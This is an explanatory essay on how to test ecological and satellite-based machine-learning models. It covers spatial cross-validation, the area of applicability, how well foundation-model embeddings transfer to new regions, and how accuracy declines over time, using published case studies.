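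### Forest biomass in central Africa

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used all three methods on one model. Foresters had measured 11.8 million trees in 113 logging concessions across five countries. From these records, the team estimated aboveground biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare, for one-kilometre squares, and kept the 28,225 squares with reliable data. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

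Biomass in these forests is autocorrelated up to about 120 km, so for the spatial test the team grouped the squares into 44 clusters up to 150 km across. For the buffered test, they used 1,000 test squares and widened the circle from 0 to 150 km in steps of 10 km, which required 16,000 models.

| How the team tested the model | R² |
|---|---|
| Random, 10 folds | 0.53 |
| Spatial, 44 clusters | 0.14 |
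| Buffered, radius 0 km | 0.50 |
| Buffered, radius 50 km | about 0.15 |
| Buffered, radius over 100 km | about 0 |

R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured values, a slightly different definition from the previous section's. The root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of an error, was also worse in the spatial test, at 77.5 tonnes per hectare compared with 56.5 in the random test. Ignoring all 36 variables and predicting the mean every time gives an RMSE of 82.

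Ploton and colleagues discarded any test square whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data. Otherwise, the buffered test could have been unfair, because removing all the nearby squares could also have removed every example of the local climate and terrain. The model therefore failed at 100 km even under conditions within its training range.

The researchers then trained a second random forest on latitude and longitude alone. It did about as well as the first at every buffer distance, which suggests that the satellite and climate variables added little beyond location. The researchers also predicted each square's location from its 36 variables, with a typical error of about 25 km. The model could therefore use the variables to identify roughly where a square was and find the biomass of nearby training squares.

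Analysts often check a model's errors for autocorrelation, which they take as a sign that the model has missed something. The check did not detect the problem here, because the flexible model had already fitted the pattern, leaving no autocorrelation in the errors from the random test. Linear models fitted to the same data overfitted less.

The model still has some use near surveyed concessions. A square next to one is about as close to the training data as a test square in the random split, so an R² of about 0.5 may be a fair estimate of the model's accuracy there. In a forest 100 km from the nearest concession, the model predicts no better than guessing the average.

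Scientists had already noticed that two widely used maps of tropical forest biomass showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, despite good validation scores. Ploton and colleagues think random validation largely explains this, but they could not prove it because the makers of those maps had not released their data. They say that far from the measurements, the maps are probably no better than simple interpolation between measured points, though they do not say that the maps are wrong. Some later work tests its models differently. *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin* mapped biomass in the same part of Africa with about 825,000 training squares, and tested its models on clusters of neighbouring squares.

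### Worms, leaves and landslides

The nematode map has a similar problem. Its makers reported an R² of 0.86 from random cross-validation, and Ploton's team got 0.8 from the same data using only coordinates. Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2023) compared random and spatial validation for this map and for a world map of specific leaf area (a leaf's area divided by its dry weight). Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* that, in this comparison, R² fell from 0.46 with random splits to 0.19 with spatial ones for nematodes, and from 0.62 to 0.30 for leaf area. The random scores of 0.86 and 0.46 for nematodes come from separate analyses, so the gap within each analysis is more informative than either score alone.

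Ludwig and colleagues also found that keeping only the variables relevant to spatial prediction made the models transfer better, without making them less accurate where samples were dense. A variable that mostly identifies a location can raise the score on a random split without improving predictions for a new region. Random splits can therefore lead developers to choose the wrong model and overestimate its accuracy. Even with fewer variables, the team could not produce reliable predictions for the whole globe.

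Schratz, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *mlr3spatiotempcv*, trained a random forest on past landslides in Ecuador. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model rates a random landslide site as riskier than a random site without one, so guessing would score 0.5. Random cross-validation with four folds gave 0.76. Holding out clusters of neighbouring sites gave 0.64 according to the paper's text, but 0.61 in its printed program output. Under the random split, a test point could lie on the same slope as a training point, or even in the same landslide. This was a software demonstration with only two repetitions, so the size of the gap is only a rough estimate.

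### The case against spatial splits

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues accepted that random cross-validation overstates accuracy when sites are clustered, and their simulation confirmed it. But they argued that spatial splits can understate accuracy just as badly, because they make the model extrapolate during the test even if it never has to on the map.

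Whether a split is too harsh or too lenient depends on where the sites are relative to the map. Suppose the model from the previous section, which copies the nearest soil moisture reading, is used with sites on an even grid, 10 km apart. No point on the map is more than about 7 km from a site, so the model's R² is at least 0.74 everywhere. A test with a 50 km buffer would understate this, giving −0.26. Now suppose the sites are 1 km apart in a few tight clusters, and most of the map is about 40 km from the nearest one. Holding out single sites gives an R² of 0.96, but the R² for most of the map is about −0.10.

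Wadoux and colleagues recommended a probability sample of the mapped area instead. Rolf defines this as a sample in which every location has some chance of being selected and the surveyors know that chance. Suppose 90% of a map is lowland, where the model's average error is 10 tonnes, and 10% is mountain, where it is 40. The average error over the map is 13. Surveyors who visit 50 random squares in each zone will get a plain average of about 25. But they know that each mountain square was nine times as likely to be visited as each lowland square, so they can give each lowland result nine times the weight, which corrects the average to 13.

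This works for any model and any arrangement of training sites, as long as the surveyors choose the test sites independently of the training. Autocorrelation doesn't bias the result, because the randomness comes from the choice of sites, not from any assumption about the forest.

A probability sample is hard to collect because somebody has to reach the chosen points, wherever they are, and measure what is there. Researchers have collected such samples for a few global maps, but Rolf says this is far from standard. Where people can read the answer off an image, they can label random locations without travelling. That won't work for worms in the soil, or for a place or period that nobody can observe.

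Rolf thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions. Wadoux asks how accurate one finished map is, averaged over its whole area, while Ploton asks whether a model can predict places unlike those near its training sites. A spatial split gives some indication of how well a model predicts such places, but it is not a valid statistical estimate of the map's average accuracy. I think this is right, but it doesn't justify the random cross-validation in later studies that cite Wadoux to defend it. His argument supports random splits only when the sites are spread fairly evenly over the map, and the sites in large pooled datasets rarely are.

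In tests on 100 simulated landscapes, Mahoney and colleagues found that spatial splits generally estimated model performance better than random ones, especially when they held out groups of neighbouring sites and added a buffer. But Hoffimann, Zortea and colleagues (2021) point out in *Geostatistical Learning* that systematic splitting introduces its own bias. They tested several error estimates on simulated data and on geophysical measurements from wells in New Zealand, and concluded that none was adequate for choosing between models when the data were spatially correlated and the distribution of the inputs had shifted.

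### Matching the split to the task

The maize rule could have three uses, and each needs its own test. Schratz and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a developer has 2,000 grid cells from 100 fields with known crops. Holding out random cells tests whether the model can predict the rest of a field whose crop is already known, which nobody needs it to do. To predict new fields in the same district, the developer should hold out whole fields. To predict a neighbouring district, it makes sense to hold out whole sub-regions.

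Nearest neighbour distance matching, which Carles Milà and colleagues proposed in 2022, turns this advice into a procedure. It measures how far each square of the map is from its nearest training site, then chooses the held-out data so that the distances from test sites to their nearest training sites have a similar distribution. In 2024, Jan Linnenbrink and colleagues published a version that holds out groups of sites instead of single sites. The resulting split is close to random if the sites cover the map evenly, and closer to a spatial split if they are clustered.

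Map-makers can also weight the test sites differently instead of changing the split. *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning*, a 2026 post on the blog Thinking in spatial patterns, argues that a plain average over test sites can mislead because some conditions are much more common on the map than among the sites. Giving more weight to sites with those conditions corrects for this but, like the importance weights in the previous section, can't help with conditions that none of the sites has.

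Burt and colleagues reached a related conclusion through theory. They proposed that any method of estimating a model's error at a set of target sites should at least be consistent. This means that as test data fill the region more and more densely, the estimate converges to the true error at those sites, wherever they are. Several common methods fail this standard.

The ordinary average error on held-out data is the same number whether the user needs predictions for the coast or the mountains. If the true errors in those two places differ, the average must be wrong for at least one of them. A random or block cross-validation score has the same problem if people use it for every possible target area.

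Using only the nearest test site also fails, because an estimate for one town then depends on a single noisy measurement, however close it is. Fixing a larger number of neighbours according to the size of the dataset doesn't help either. Burt and colleagues proved that every such rule fails for some arrangement of sites, because the right number depends on where the test data lie.

Their own method passes. It averages the model's loss at the k test sites nearest to each target, and chooses k to make the following limit on the estimate's error as small as possible:

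Lρ + β‖w‖.

Here ρ is the largest distance from any target to its k-th nearest test site, and L is the limit on how fast the model's average loss changes with distance. The first term grows with k because the method uses more distant test sites. In the second term, ‖w‖ measures how much the estimate depends on a few test sites, and β depends on the desired confidence and the largest possible loss. For a single target, this term equals Hoeffding's margin for k test examples. With losses between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, it is 0.34 for 16 neighbours and 0.085 for 256. L is usually unknown, and the team then sets it to 1. This keeps the consistency guarantee, but the formula no longer gives a reliable limit for a particular dataset.

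In one experiment, a model trained on flat prices outside London was used to predict prices in London. The test data contained 31,484 sales outside the city and 21,179 inside it. The plain average substantially underestimated the error in London, while both nearest-neighbour estimates did reasonably well. But in a partly simulated test on air temperature in five large American cities, the plain average was usually slightly more accurate than the new method.

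However, the test data included thousands of London sales. Consistency concerns what happens as data accumulate around the target, and Burt and colleagues state that it doesn't cover extrapolation far from the data. A method can therefore pass their test and still give a poor estimate for a region with no records.

### A simulated Amazon

In May 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues tested what happens in such a region by reproducing and extending Wadoux's simulation. They used a random forest with 28 climate and satellite variables to map aboveground biomass in part of the Amazon basin. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth for every square, so they could calculate the model's true error.

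They spread the training sites at random over the area, spread them unevenly so that some parts had none, packed them into clusters, or confined them to one region and had the model predict another. For each of these four arrangements, they estimated the error with random cross-validation, spatial blocks, distance matching and an independent random sample of the whole prediction area. They repeated everything 100 times and compared each estimated RMSE with the true one.

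To measure how much extrapolation each arrangement required, they compared two sets of distances. One set runs from each training site to its nearest fellow training site, and the other from each square of the map to its nearest training site. They measured the difference between the sets as the Wasserstein distance, which, for sets of equal size, is the average gap between values after sorting both sets and pairing them in order. If three training sites have neighbours 1, 2 and 3 km away, and three map squares are 2, 12 and 31 km from a site, the gaps are 1, 10 and 28 km and the Wasserstein distance is 13 km. The Wasserstein distance was small for the randomly spread sites, grew as the sites became more clustered, and was largest for the separate region. The team concludes that interpolation and extrapolation are two ends of a continuum, and that most real maps lie between them.

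Random cross-validation worked when the sites were spread at random but otherwise tended to understate the error. Spatial blocks greatly overstated the error when the sites were spread at random or nearly so, as Wadoux had found. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the first three arrangements, including the clustered one.

In the new region, every form of cross-validation overestimated the model's accuracy. Distance matching and spatial blocks could imitate the long distances much better than random splits, but they could still only hold out parts of the training region, and no part of it differed from the rest as much as the new region did. The independent random sample avoids this problem, but it requires measurements from the new region, which a user of the model there would lack.

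Linnenbrink and Meyer helped develop distance matching, so an independent comparison would be useful. Their test also covers one area and one type of model. The "true" forest was a map that other researchers had made with a model, and it may well be easier to predict from satellite variables than a real forest. If so, the random forest model's accuracy in this simulation is a poor guide to its accuracy on real forests, but the comparison between validation methods should be less affected.

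### The area of applicability

If no split can imitate the new region, a map-maker can at least mark the part of the map where the score applies. Meyer and Pebesma call this part the area of applicability and define it as the area where the cross-validation error holds on average.

To find it, they calculate how much each square of the map differs from the training data. They first divide each input variable by its standard deviation, so that millimetres of rain and degrees of temperature are comparable. They then multiply each variable by its importance in the trained model. In their example the importance ranges from 1.5 to 12, so a difference in the most important variable counts eight times as much as one in the least important. After that, they measure the distance d from the square to the most similar training site, in terms of these weighted variables instead of kilometres. The dissimilarity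 index is

DI = d / (average distance between all pairs of training sites).

An index of 0 means that a training site has exactly the same inputs as the new place. In one illustration, the distance from the new place to the most similar training site is 2.46, and the average distance between training sites is 2.29. The index is 2.46 divided by 2.29, or 1.07, so the new place differs more from its closest match than training sites differ from one another on average.

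Meyer and Pebesma use the cross-validation to set the threshold. For each training site, they calculate the index relative to the most similar site in a different fold, because the model tested on a site has not learned from others in the same fold. The threshold is the value that 95% of training sites fall below, and any square of the map above it is outside the area of applicability.

They chose 95% after testing several thresholds on 972 simulated maps of Europe, built from 81 versions of the quantity to predict, four sample sizes and three random draws of the sites. With this threshold, the true error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average. In one example with 50 training sites, cross-validation gave an RMSE of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

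A more common measure of uncertainty is how much predictions vary among the trees in a random forest. In that example, this variation did not match the pattern of true errors, while the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with them. Trees tend to give constant predictions beyond the training data, so their predictions can vary little even in places the training data doesn't cover.

The area of applicability depends on how the map-maker splits the data. In another example, with 500 sites in 50 clusters, random cross-validation gave an RMSE of 0.021 and a small area of applicability, where the true error was 0.024. Spatial cross-validation gave an RMSE of 0.039 and a considerably larger area, where the true error was 0.043. So a random score can be accurate if the map-maker also shows how little of the map it covers. In the simulated Amazon, too, the cross-validation scores were closer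 to the true error when Linnenbrink and colleagues counted only the squares inside the area.

The method has some known weaknesses. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can alter the area a lot. A single unusual training site can also bring a whole type of landscape inside the area. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an additional check for this problem, which counts the training sites within the threshold of each square. The cross-validation score is no evidence about predictions outside the area, though they may still be correct.

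More seriously, the index can only compare variables that the model uses. In the 972 simulations, the mapped quantity was a clear function of the available inputs, so most large errors came from unfamiliar inputs, which the index can detect. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the index will track errors less well when the inputs are weak predictors. In Ploton's forest study, R² fell to about zero in the buffered test, even though that test used only squares whose inputs were within the range of the training data.

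The dissimilarity index can fail completely, as the maize rule shows. If the training data from the old county include a field with a greenness of 0.6, a northern field with the same greenness has an index of 0, the best possible value, even though it is only about half as likely to contain maize as the field it matches.

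## How much accuracy do models lose in new regions?

Crop records from the north can show that green fields mean something different there, which an index of how unusual a field looks cannot. Several teams have tested models this way, training them in some regions and checking their predictions against known outcomes in others. The loss in accuracy ranges from almost none to so much that the model does worse than guessing the same value every time, and distance alone doesn't predict how large it will be.

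### The Americas and Africa

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) brings together ten datasets in which the test cases differ from the training cases in a realistic way, such as coming from another hospital, camera, country or year. One has about 524,000 satellite images, and the task is to name the land use in each, such as a residential area or a recreation facility. In the paper's first figure, a model trained on a mixture of regions gets 55.3% of the images right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

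That gap of 22.5 points is for Africa because Koh and colleagues usually judge a model by its worst group, and Africa is the worst of the five regions. Africa was not entirely new to the model, since the training data include African images, though relatively few. The test images all date from later years than the training images, so some of the loss may come from changes over time. African land use may also be harder to recognise however many examples a model gets. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train a second model with plenty of African data and test it on the same African images.

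Another WILDS task tests how well a model predicts household wealth from satellite images in countries left out of its training data. It uses 19,669 images from 23 countries and also measures accuracy separately for rural and urban areas. Accuracy fell substantially, as it did on all ten WILDS datasets, and existing training methods for handling such shifts didn't close the gap. However, Koh and colleagues only accepted datasets that showed a large drop. They rejected candidate datasets from medicine, education and other fields when the shift made little difference. WILDS is therefore good evidence that large losses happen, but it can't show how common they are.

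Rolf recounts that in 2016 Neal Jean and colleagues trained a model to predict poverty in one country and tested it in another, repeating this for different pairs of countries. She also cites 2021 work by her and others, which found that the distance over which a model can still predict varies a lot between quantities. Autocorrelation alone could produce such differences. In the earlier soil moisture example, copying a reading from 20 km away gave an R² of 0.34. For a quantity whose correlation fades ten times as slowly with distance, copying from 200 km away does equally well.

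### Images of the whole planet

Developers have since built Earth-observation foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge archives of unlabelled satellite data through tasks such as filling in a hidden part of an image. The network turns each place into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the satellites recorded there. A user with limited field measurements can train a much smaller model, called a head, to predict the outcome from the embedding.

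One of the best known is AlphaEarth Foundations, from Google DeepMind. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data as about 3 billion observations from about 5 million locations worldwide, including optical images, radar, laser measurements, climate, elevation and Wikipedia articles about places. Google publishes the model's output as 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land in each year from 2017 to 2024. Prithvi-EO-2.0, from NASA and IBM, was also trained on data from around the world, according to *Towards Scalable and Generalizable Earth Observation Data Mining via Foundation Model Composition* (2025).

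These models are the best reason to think that the problem of new regions is going away. If the training images span the globe, few places will be unlike any in the training data. Better inputs can also remove what looks like a concept shift. The maize rule failed in the north because its inputs didn't distinguish warm valleys from cool ones. An embedding that reflects a whole year of temperatures and images could separate the two. The old county had a few fields in cool valleys, so a head could learn from them what greenness means in a cool valley and make correct predictions in the north without any northern crop records.

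Without those few fields, the embedding would still differ for northern fields, but the head would have no examples from which to learn how that difference relates to the crop.

### Continents without labels

Sialelli, Scheibenreif and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation*, used about 16 million samples from 11 regions, with biomass estimates from GEDI, a laser instrument in orbit. For each of three continents, they trained one model only on that continent and another on everything except that continent, then scored both on the same test sites, a comparison the WILDS figure lacks. They did this with AlphaEarth embeddings and with conventional inputs, such as satellite bands, radar, land cover and a map of tree height. The errors below are RMSE in tonnes per hectare.

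| Continent | Inputs | Trained there | Trained elsewhere | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Conventional | 31.4 | 40.8 | 30% |
| Africa | AlphaEarth | 29.2 | 35.1 | 20% |
| South America | Conventional | 28.9 | 42.4 | 47% |
| South America | AlphaEarth | 25.6 | 32.1 | 25% |
| South Asia | Conventional | 77.2 | 79.3 | 3% |
| South Asia | AlphaEarth | 69.4 | 99.3 | 43% |

In Africa and South America, the embeddings reduced the loss considerably but did not eliminate it. In South Asia they made it much larger, and the model was 25% worse than the one with conventional inputs. All of that deficit came from forests with high biomass. The team tested whether land cover, terrain, the relation between tree height and biomass, or the embeddings' distance from the training data explained the deficit, and none did. Measuring dissimilarity from the training data might therefore not have warned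 a map-maker of the problem. Adding land cover, slope and coordinates to the embeddings reduced the error to 80.9, about the same as with the conventional inputs. Sialelli and colleagues point out that such failures could easily go unnoticed, because independent measurements are scarce in much of the world.

This test held out only the labels. AlphaEarth's training data were global and included GEDI's measurements of vegetation height, which are closely related to the biomass figures. The team dropped any test site that coincided with one of AlphaEarth's published training locations, but the network had still learned from other places on the same continents. The loss might be larger in a region that was also new to the network. Each "continent" also consists of very few places. The African samples come from Ghana and Tanzania, and the South Asian ones from Nepal and the Chinese province of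 Shaanxi. Two successes and one failure are too few to show how often the embeddings would help on another continent.

The team also trained models on all the regions together, including the target. With AlphaEarth embeddings, the error in Africa was 29.2, the same as for the model trained on Africa alone, so the data from the other continents added nothing measurable. Broad coverage removed the loss once it included biomass estimates from Africa, but Africa was then no longer a new region.

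The most encouraging evidence for the coverage argument is a separate check against forest inventories, research plots and airborne laser surveys. The AlphaEarth model had labels from only 11 regions, yet its RMSE was 44.8 tonnes, compared with 45.8 for the European Space Agency's globally calibrated biomass map. That comparison averages over 10 km cells, and about 78% of the plots were within 1,500 km of a training sample. It shows that labels from a few well-spread regions can produce a world map that is reasonably accurate on average, though the map could still be badly wrong in one part of the world.

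### Crop yields in Argentina

Crop yields gave a much worse result. Ma and colleagues predicted average yields for American counties, using either AlphaEarth embeddings or conventional features from Landsat images and weather records. For an in-region score, they held out whole groups of counties from the same state and year. They then split the Corn Belt into an eastern and a western region with different climates, and trained on one to predict the other. Finally, they used models trained on American soybeans to predict soybean yields in Argentina. These are the R² values for random forests:

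| Test | Crop | AlphaEarth | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-region | Maize | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| East to west | Maize | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| West to east | Maize | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| In-region | Soybeans | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| East to west | Soybeans | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| West to east | Soybeans | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| US to Argentina | Soybeans | −2.13 | 0.27 |

An R² of −2.13 means that the model's squared error was about three times that of predicting the Argentine average every time. The AlphaEarth model's R² was negative in all six years tested. The model using conventional features did better but still lost most of its accuracy. Even within the Corn Belt, the AlphaEarth model failed when transferred in one of the two directions.

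The direction of transfer mattered a lot. Ma and colleagues suggest that the west gave better training data because it includes more states and therefore more varied conditions. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) mentions that classifiers trained on AlphaEarth data from Japan were 88% to 95% accurate in the United States, while those trained in the United States didn't work in Japan. So successful transfer between two regions is only weak evidence about transfer in the opposite direction.

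The results also depended on what was being predicted. The embeddings and the conventional features transferred about equally well for mapping cover crops, which farmers grow between harvests to protect the soil. In predicting the share of farmland with little or no ploughing, the embeddings did better than the conventional features going from west to east (0.43 compared with 0.21) and worse going from east to west (−0.35 compared with 0.11).

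### Familiar images, unfamiliar outcomes

Unfamiliar images probably don't explain the failure in Argentina, because AlphaEarth's training locations are spread so widely. But the yield model was trained without any Argentine yields. In the error bound from *A theory of learning from different domains*, training on global images can at best reduce D, the measurable difference between the inputs in the two places. It doesn't guarantee a small λ, the error that remains when no single rule works in both.

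In this case the embeddings may not even have reduced D. When Ma and colleagues plotted them, the eastern and western counties formed largely separate groups that overlapped only near the boundary. A head trained on the east had learned which eastern embeddings go with high yields, but most western embeddings were unlike any it had been trained on. Ma and colleagues suspect that AlphaEarth's training is partly responsible, because encoding where a place is helps a network predict elevation and gravity or match images to local Wikipedia articles.

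*Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) supports this suspicion. It tested three foundation models on solar farms, to keep the type of site constant, and found that other models could estimate a farm's location from its embedding. AlphaEarth's embeddings gave the most accurate estimates. Since 81.3% of the farms were in Spain, the result is weak evidence of how precise such estimates would be worldwide. But rough locations were enough to make Ploton's forest model go wrong in the same way, so embeddings that reveal location bring back the problem of using coordinates as inputs.

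Sialelli and colleagues cite a study of irrigated cropland that similarly attributed the loss of accuracy in new regions to local associations the classifier learned from its labels, rather than to the embeddings alone.

Other pretrained models besides AlphaEarth also do worse in new regions. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) tested eight, including TerraMind, Copernicus-FM and Galileo. It used labels from outside Africa to adapt each model to predict biomass, which mammals live in an area, and the nitrogen, organic carbon and acidity of the soil. On every task except biomass, the models did significantly worse in Africa than on randomly held-out sites elsewhere, although their pretraining was global. As with the WILDS figure, the African sites may be harder to predict, and without a model trained on African labels, we can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

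Gordon and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on all 12 kinds of data in their collection. It ranked fourth in Africa, just ahead of Galileo. They still think pretraining on African images helped models predict organic carbon and acidity, and suggest that adapting a model to the rest of the world may erase some of what it had learned about Africa. Giving the same model more kinds of input sometimes made its soil predictions in Africa worse, perhaps because it had more local patterns to fit.

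Prithvi's record in new regions is mixed. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) summarises recent crop yield studies in which embeddings from AlphaEarth and the first Prithvi model reached an R² near 0.80 in the United States. Their accuracy fell sharply in Argentina or sub-Saharan Africa, where they did no better than simple measures of colour. For floods, however, *Prithvi-Complimentary Adaptive Fusion Encoder (CAFE)* (2026) cites a model that combined Prithvi with a standard image network and gained 5% on held-out sites. Part of the difference is probably that water is visible in an image wherever it lies, while a harvest also depends on soil, seed and farming practice. This explanation fits Gordon's results for biomass and soil, but not the results from South Asia, where the embeddings failed even for biomass.

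### Choosing between models

Models mostly kept their ranking on the second ImageNet test and on most of the shifts that Miller examined, some of which came from WILDS. He found that the link between old and new accuracy held across network designs, training set sizes and methods meant to make models more robust. This pattern is called accuracy on the line, after the title of a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues. If it holds for a new region, developers can still use the old test score to choose the best model there.

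If one model is better than another at every kind of case, it should rank higher in a new region too. The ranking can change when a model gains on common cases at the expense of cases that are rare in the old region. The maize rule gets 50% of fields with middling greenness right and 94% of the others, so its accuracy was 85% in the old county and 72% in the poor-soil county, which has more middling fields. A rule that gets 60% and 95% right is more accurate in both counties, scoring 88% and 78%. But a rule that gets 35% of the middling fields and 99% of the others right scores 86% in the old county, one point above the original rule, and 67% in the poor-soil county, five points below it.

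Miller took the regularity of the lines as a sign that they reflect the datasets, and doubted that new algorithms alone would remove the drops. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) had found that only larger training sets helped broadly, and that even 1,000 times more data fell far short of closing the gap. Both studies used an earlier generation of models, and neither tested satellite embeddings.

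In several cases, the satellite model with the better test score has done worse in a new region. On the full biomass test, Sialelli's AlphaEarth model had a lower error than the conventional one (50.9 compared with 53.7 tonnes), but in South Asia without local labels its error was much higher. When Ma and colleagues held out whole years in the United States, AlphaEarth was slightly ahead on soybeans (an R² of 0.74 compared with 0.71), but the other model was the better choice for Argentina.

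AlphaEarth's rank can also rise in a new region. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) reports that its ranking of image models "inverts sharply" when they are transferred to the United Kingdom from another continent without any UK census data. AlphaEarth scored 0.515 and SatCLIP, which learns by matching images to coordinates, scored 0.513, while RemoteCLIP, which relies on features aligned with language, scored 0.388. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) compared how well models keep their accuracy across several kinds of shift, including changes of region, sensor and period. After full retraining, no model came first on more than two kinds of shift.

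These reversals are few and involve very different kinds of input, whereas many of the models behind Miller's lines were similar to one another. An old test score is probably still a fair guide for choosing among similar models. Even then, a developer needs outcomes from the new region to fit the line, and anyone who has enough of them can measure the chosen model's accuracy there directly.

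## How much accuracy do models lose as time passes?

Anyone with several years of records can estimate how much accuracy a model loses over time without waiting for new data. They train the model on the earlier records, then compare its predictions for the later ones with what happened. Researchers have done this with photographs, hospital records, flight delays and news. Models usually do worse on the later records, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly 20 percentage points, and it can differ greatly between two models trained on the same data.

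### Splitting by date

Suppose somebody surveyed the maize rule's county every July from 2018 to 2025. A random split puts fields from all eight summers into both the training data and the test data. A time-ordered split trains on 2018 to 2023 and tests on 2024 and 2025, so every test case is later than every training case. The random split measures how well the rule predicts for other fields in summers it was trained on, while the time-ordered split measures how well it predicts for summers it has no examples from. The first task was much easier in the earlier random-walk calculation.

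As with maps, the right way to split data for testing depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, describes two people with the same financial transactions. Alice wants to know which past transactions were fraudulent. Her unchecked transactions come from the same period as her checked ones, so the two groups are exchangeable. A random split suits her, and a time-ordered split would understate her model's accuracy. Bob wants to stop fraud in new transactions as they arrive, so a random split would overstate his model's accuracy.

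*Aeolus* (2025) presents a collection of flight records and tests seven models that predict late arrivals, with the records split by date and at random. AUC, the score used in the landslide test, was on average 0.057 higher with the random split. A simple neural network scored 0.600 when the records were split by date and 0.645 when they were split at random. Since guessing scores 0.5, the random split made the network's advantage over guessing look about 45% larger. This is probably because one storm delays many flights, and a random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data. The network's plain accuracy was about 69% with either split, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

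Many developers can't split their data by date because it lacks timestamps. In *TabReD* (2024), Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues examined 100 datasets that researchers use to compare models for tabular data. Among those without other faults, 53 might contain changes over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for them.

### Slow drift, breaks and seasons

People who study data streams classify changes over time. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (2026), for example, scores models separately on abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring changes, and on streams that don't change. In an incremental change, conditions shift in small steps. In a gradual change, old and new conditions alternate for a while, with the new ones becoming more common.

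A developer can detect a slow change of either kind by testing the model on a long enough past period. If the maize rule's error rises by one percentage point a year from 15%, tests on the next three summers will give about 16%, 17% and 18%. The developer can then expect about 19% in the fourth summer if the trend continues.

A sudden break affects the test score only if it happens during the test period. Suppose breaks, such as a new wheat variety that stays green into August, occur at random once every ten years on average. The chance of at least one break is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%, in a two-year test period and 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, in the next five years of use. Ten years without a break are only weak evidence that breaks are rare. At a rate of 0.3 breaks a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years is exp(−3), or about 5%, so that rate is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence.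 It would mean a 26% chance of a break in the coming year.

Seasons recur, so a developer can train a model to handle them, but only with records that cover the whole cycle. If a developer trains a crop model on data from April to June and tests it on data from July, the seasonal shift will look like an abrupt change. If the developer trains it on full years but tests it only on July data, the score will apply only to July.

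*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a study of changes over time, cites the well-known failure of a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. The model did very well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted twice the true number of cases, so its early results were poor evidence of how searches would relate to illness five years later.

### Photographs, patients and headlines

Yao and colleagues collected five datasets with dated examples, covering six tasks. They trained models on the earlier years, then tested them on held-out examples from those years, for an in-period score, and on examples from later years. For the yearbook photographs, the training data ran from 1930 to 1969 and the test data from 1970 to 2013. The scores below are percentages of correct predictions, except for deaths in hospital, where the score is AUC times 100.

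| Task | In-period score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil's gender from a yearbook photo | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news item from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The six gaps average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-period score, although the paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%. Some later scores varied a lot between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points for predicting deaths in hospital and 6 for the yearbook photographs. On the hospital and satellite tasks, accuracy was lower in years further from the training period, but yearbook models did better on photographs from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986.

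Like WILDS, the benchmark by Yao and colleagues includes only datasets with a substantial drop, so the table can't show how common such losses are. The drop also had to be gradual, which excludes sudden drops.

They also tried 13 training methods, most of them meant to make models more robust, and none was consistently better than plain training. One method, elastic weight consolidation, limits changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data. It raised the later score for predicting readmissions by 5 points but lowered the later score for predicting deaths by 11, though both tasks use the same hospital records. Averaging a network's parameters during training closed about a quarter of the gap on the yearbook photographs but did slightly worse than plain training on research papers. A developer would need the later outcomes to know which method to pick.

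Later studies have mostly agreed. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) improved many of these methods' accuracy on later data by weighting the data differently, but tested this only on the yearbook photographs. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) argues that a gap in these tests often means that models adapt late to a change rather than failing to generalise at all. If so, part of the loss is temporary, but only for models that keep receiving new labelled data.

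Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, trained a network on one period after another, saved its parameters each time, and tried to predict the next period's parameters from the saved ones. If a parameter rose from 2.0 to 2.3 over the last period, the simplest extrapolation sets it to 2.6 for the next. This did worse than using the latest model unchanged. When they used later data to find the ideal step for one news task, it was often smaller than the last change and sometimes in the opposite direction. None of their methods consistently beat the latest model. They conclude that researchers should state reasonable assumptions about how the data change, since without any, future data can be arbitrarily different.

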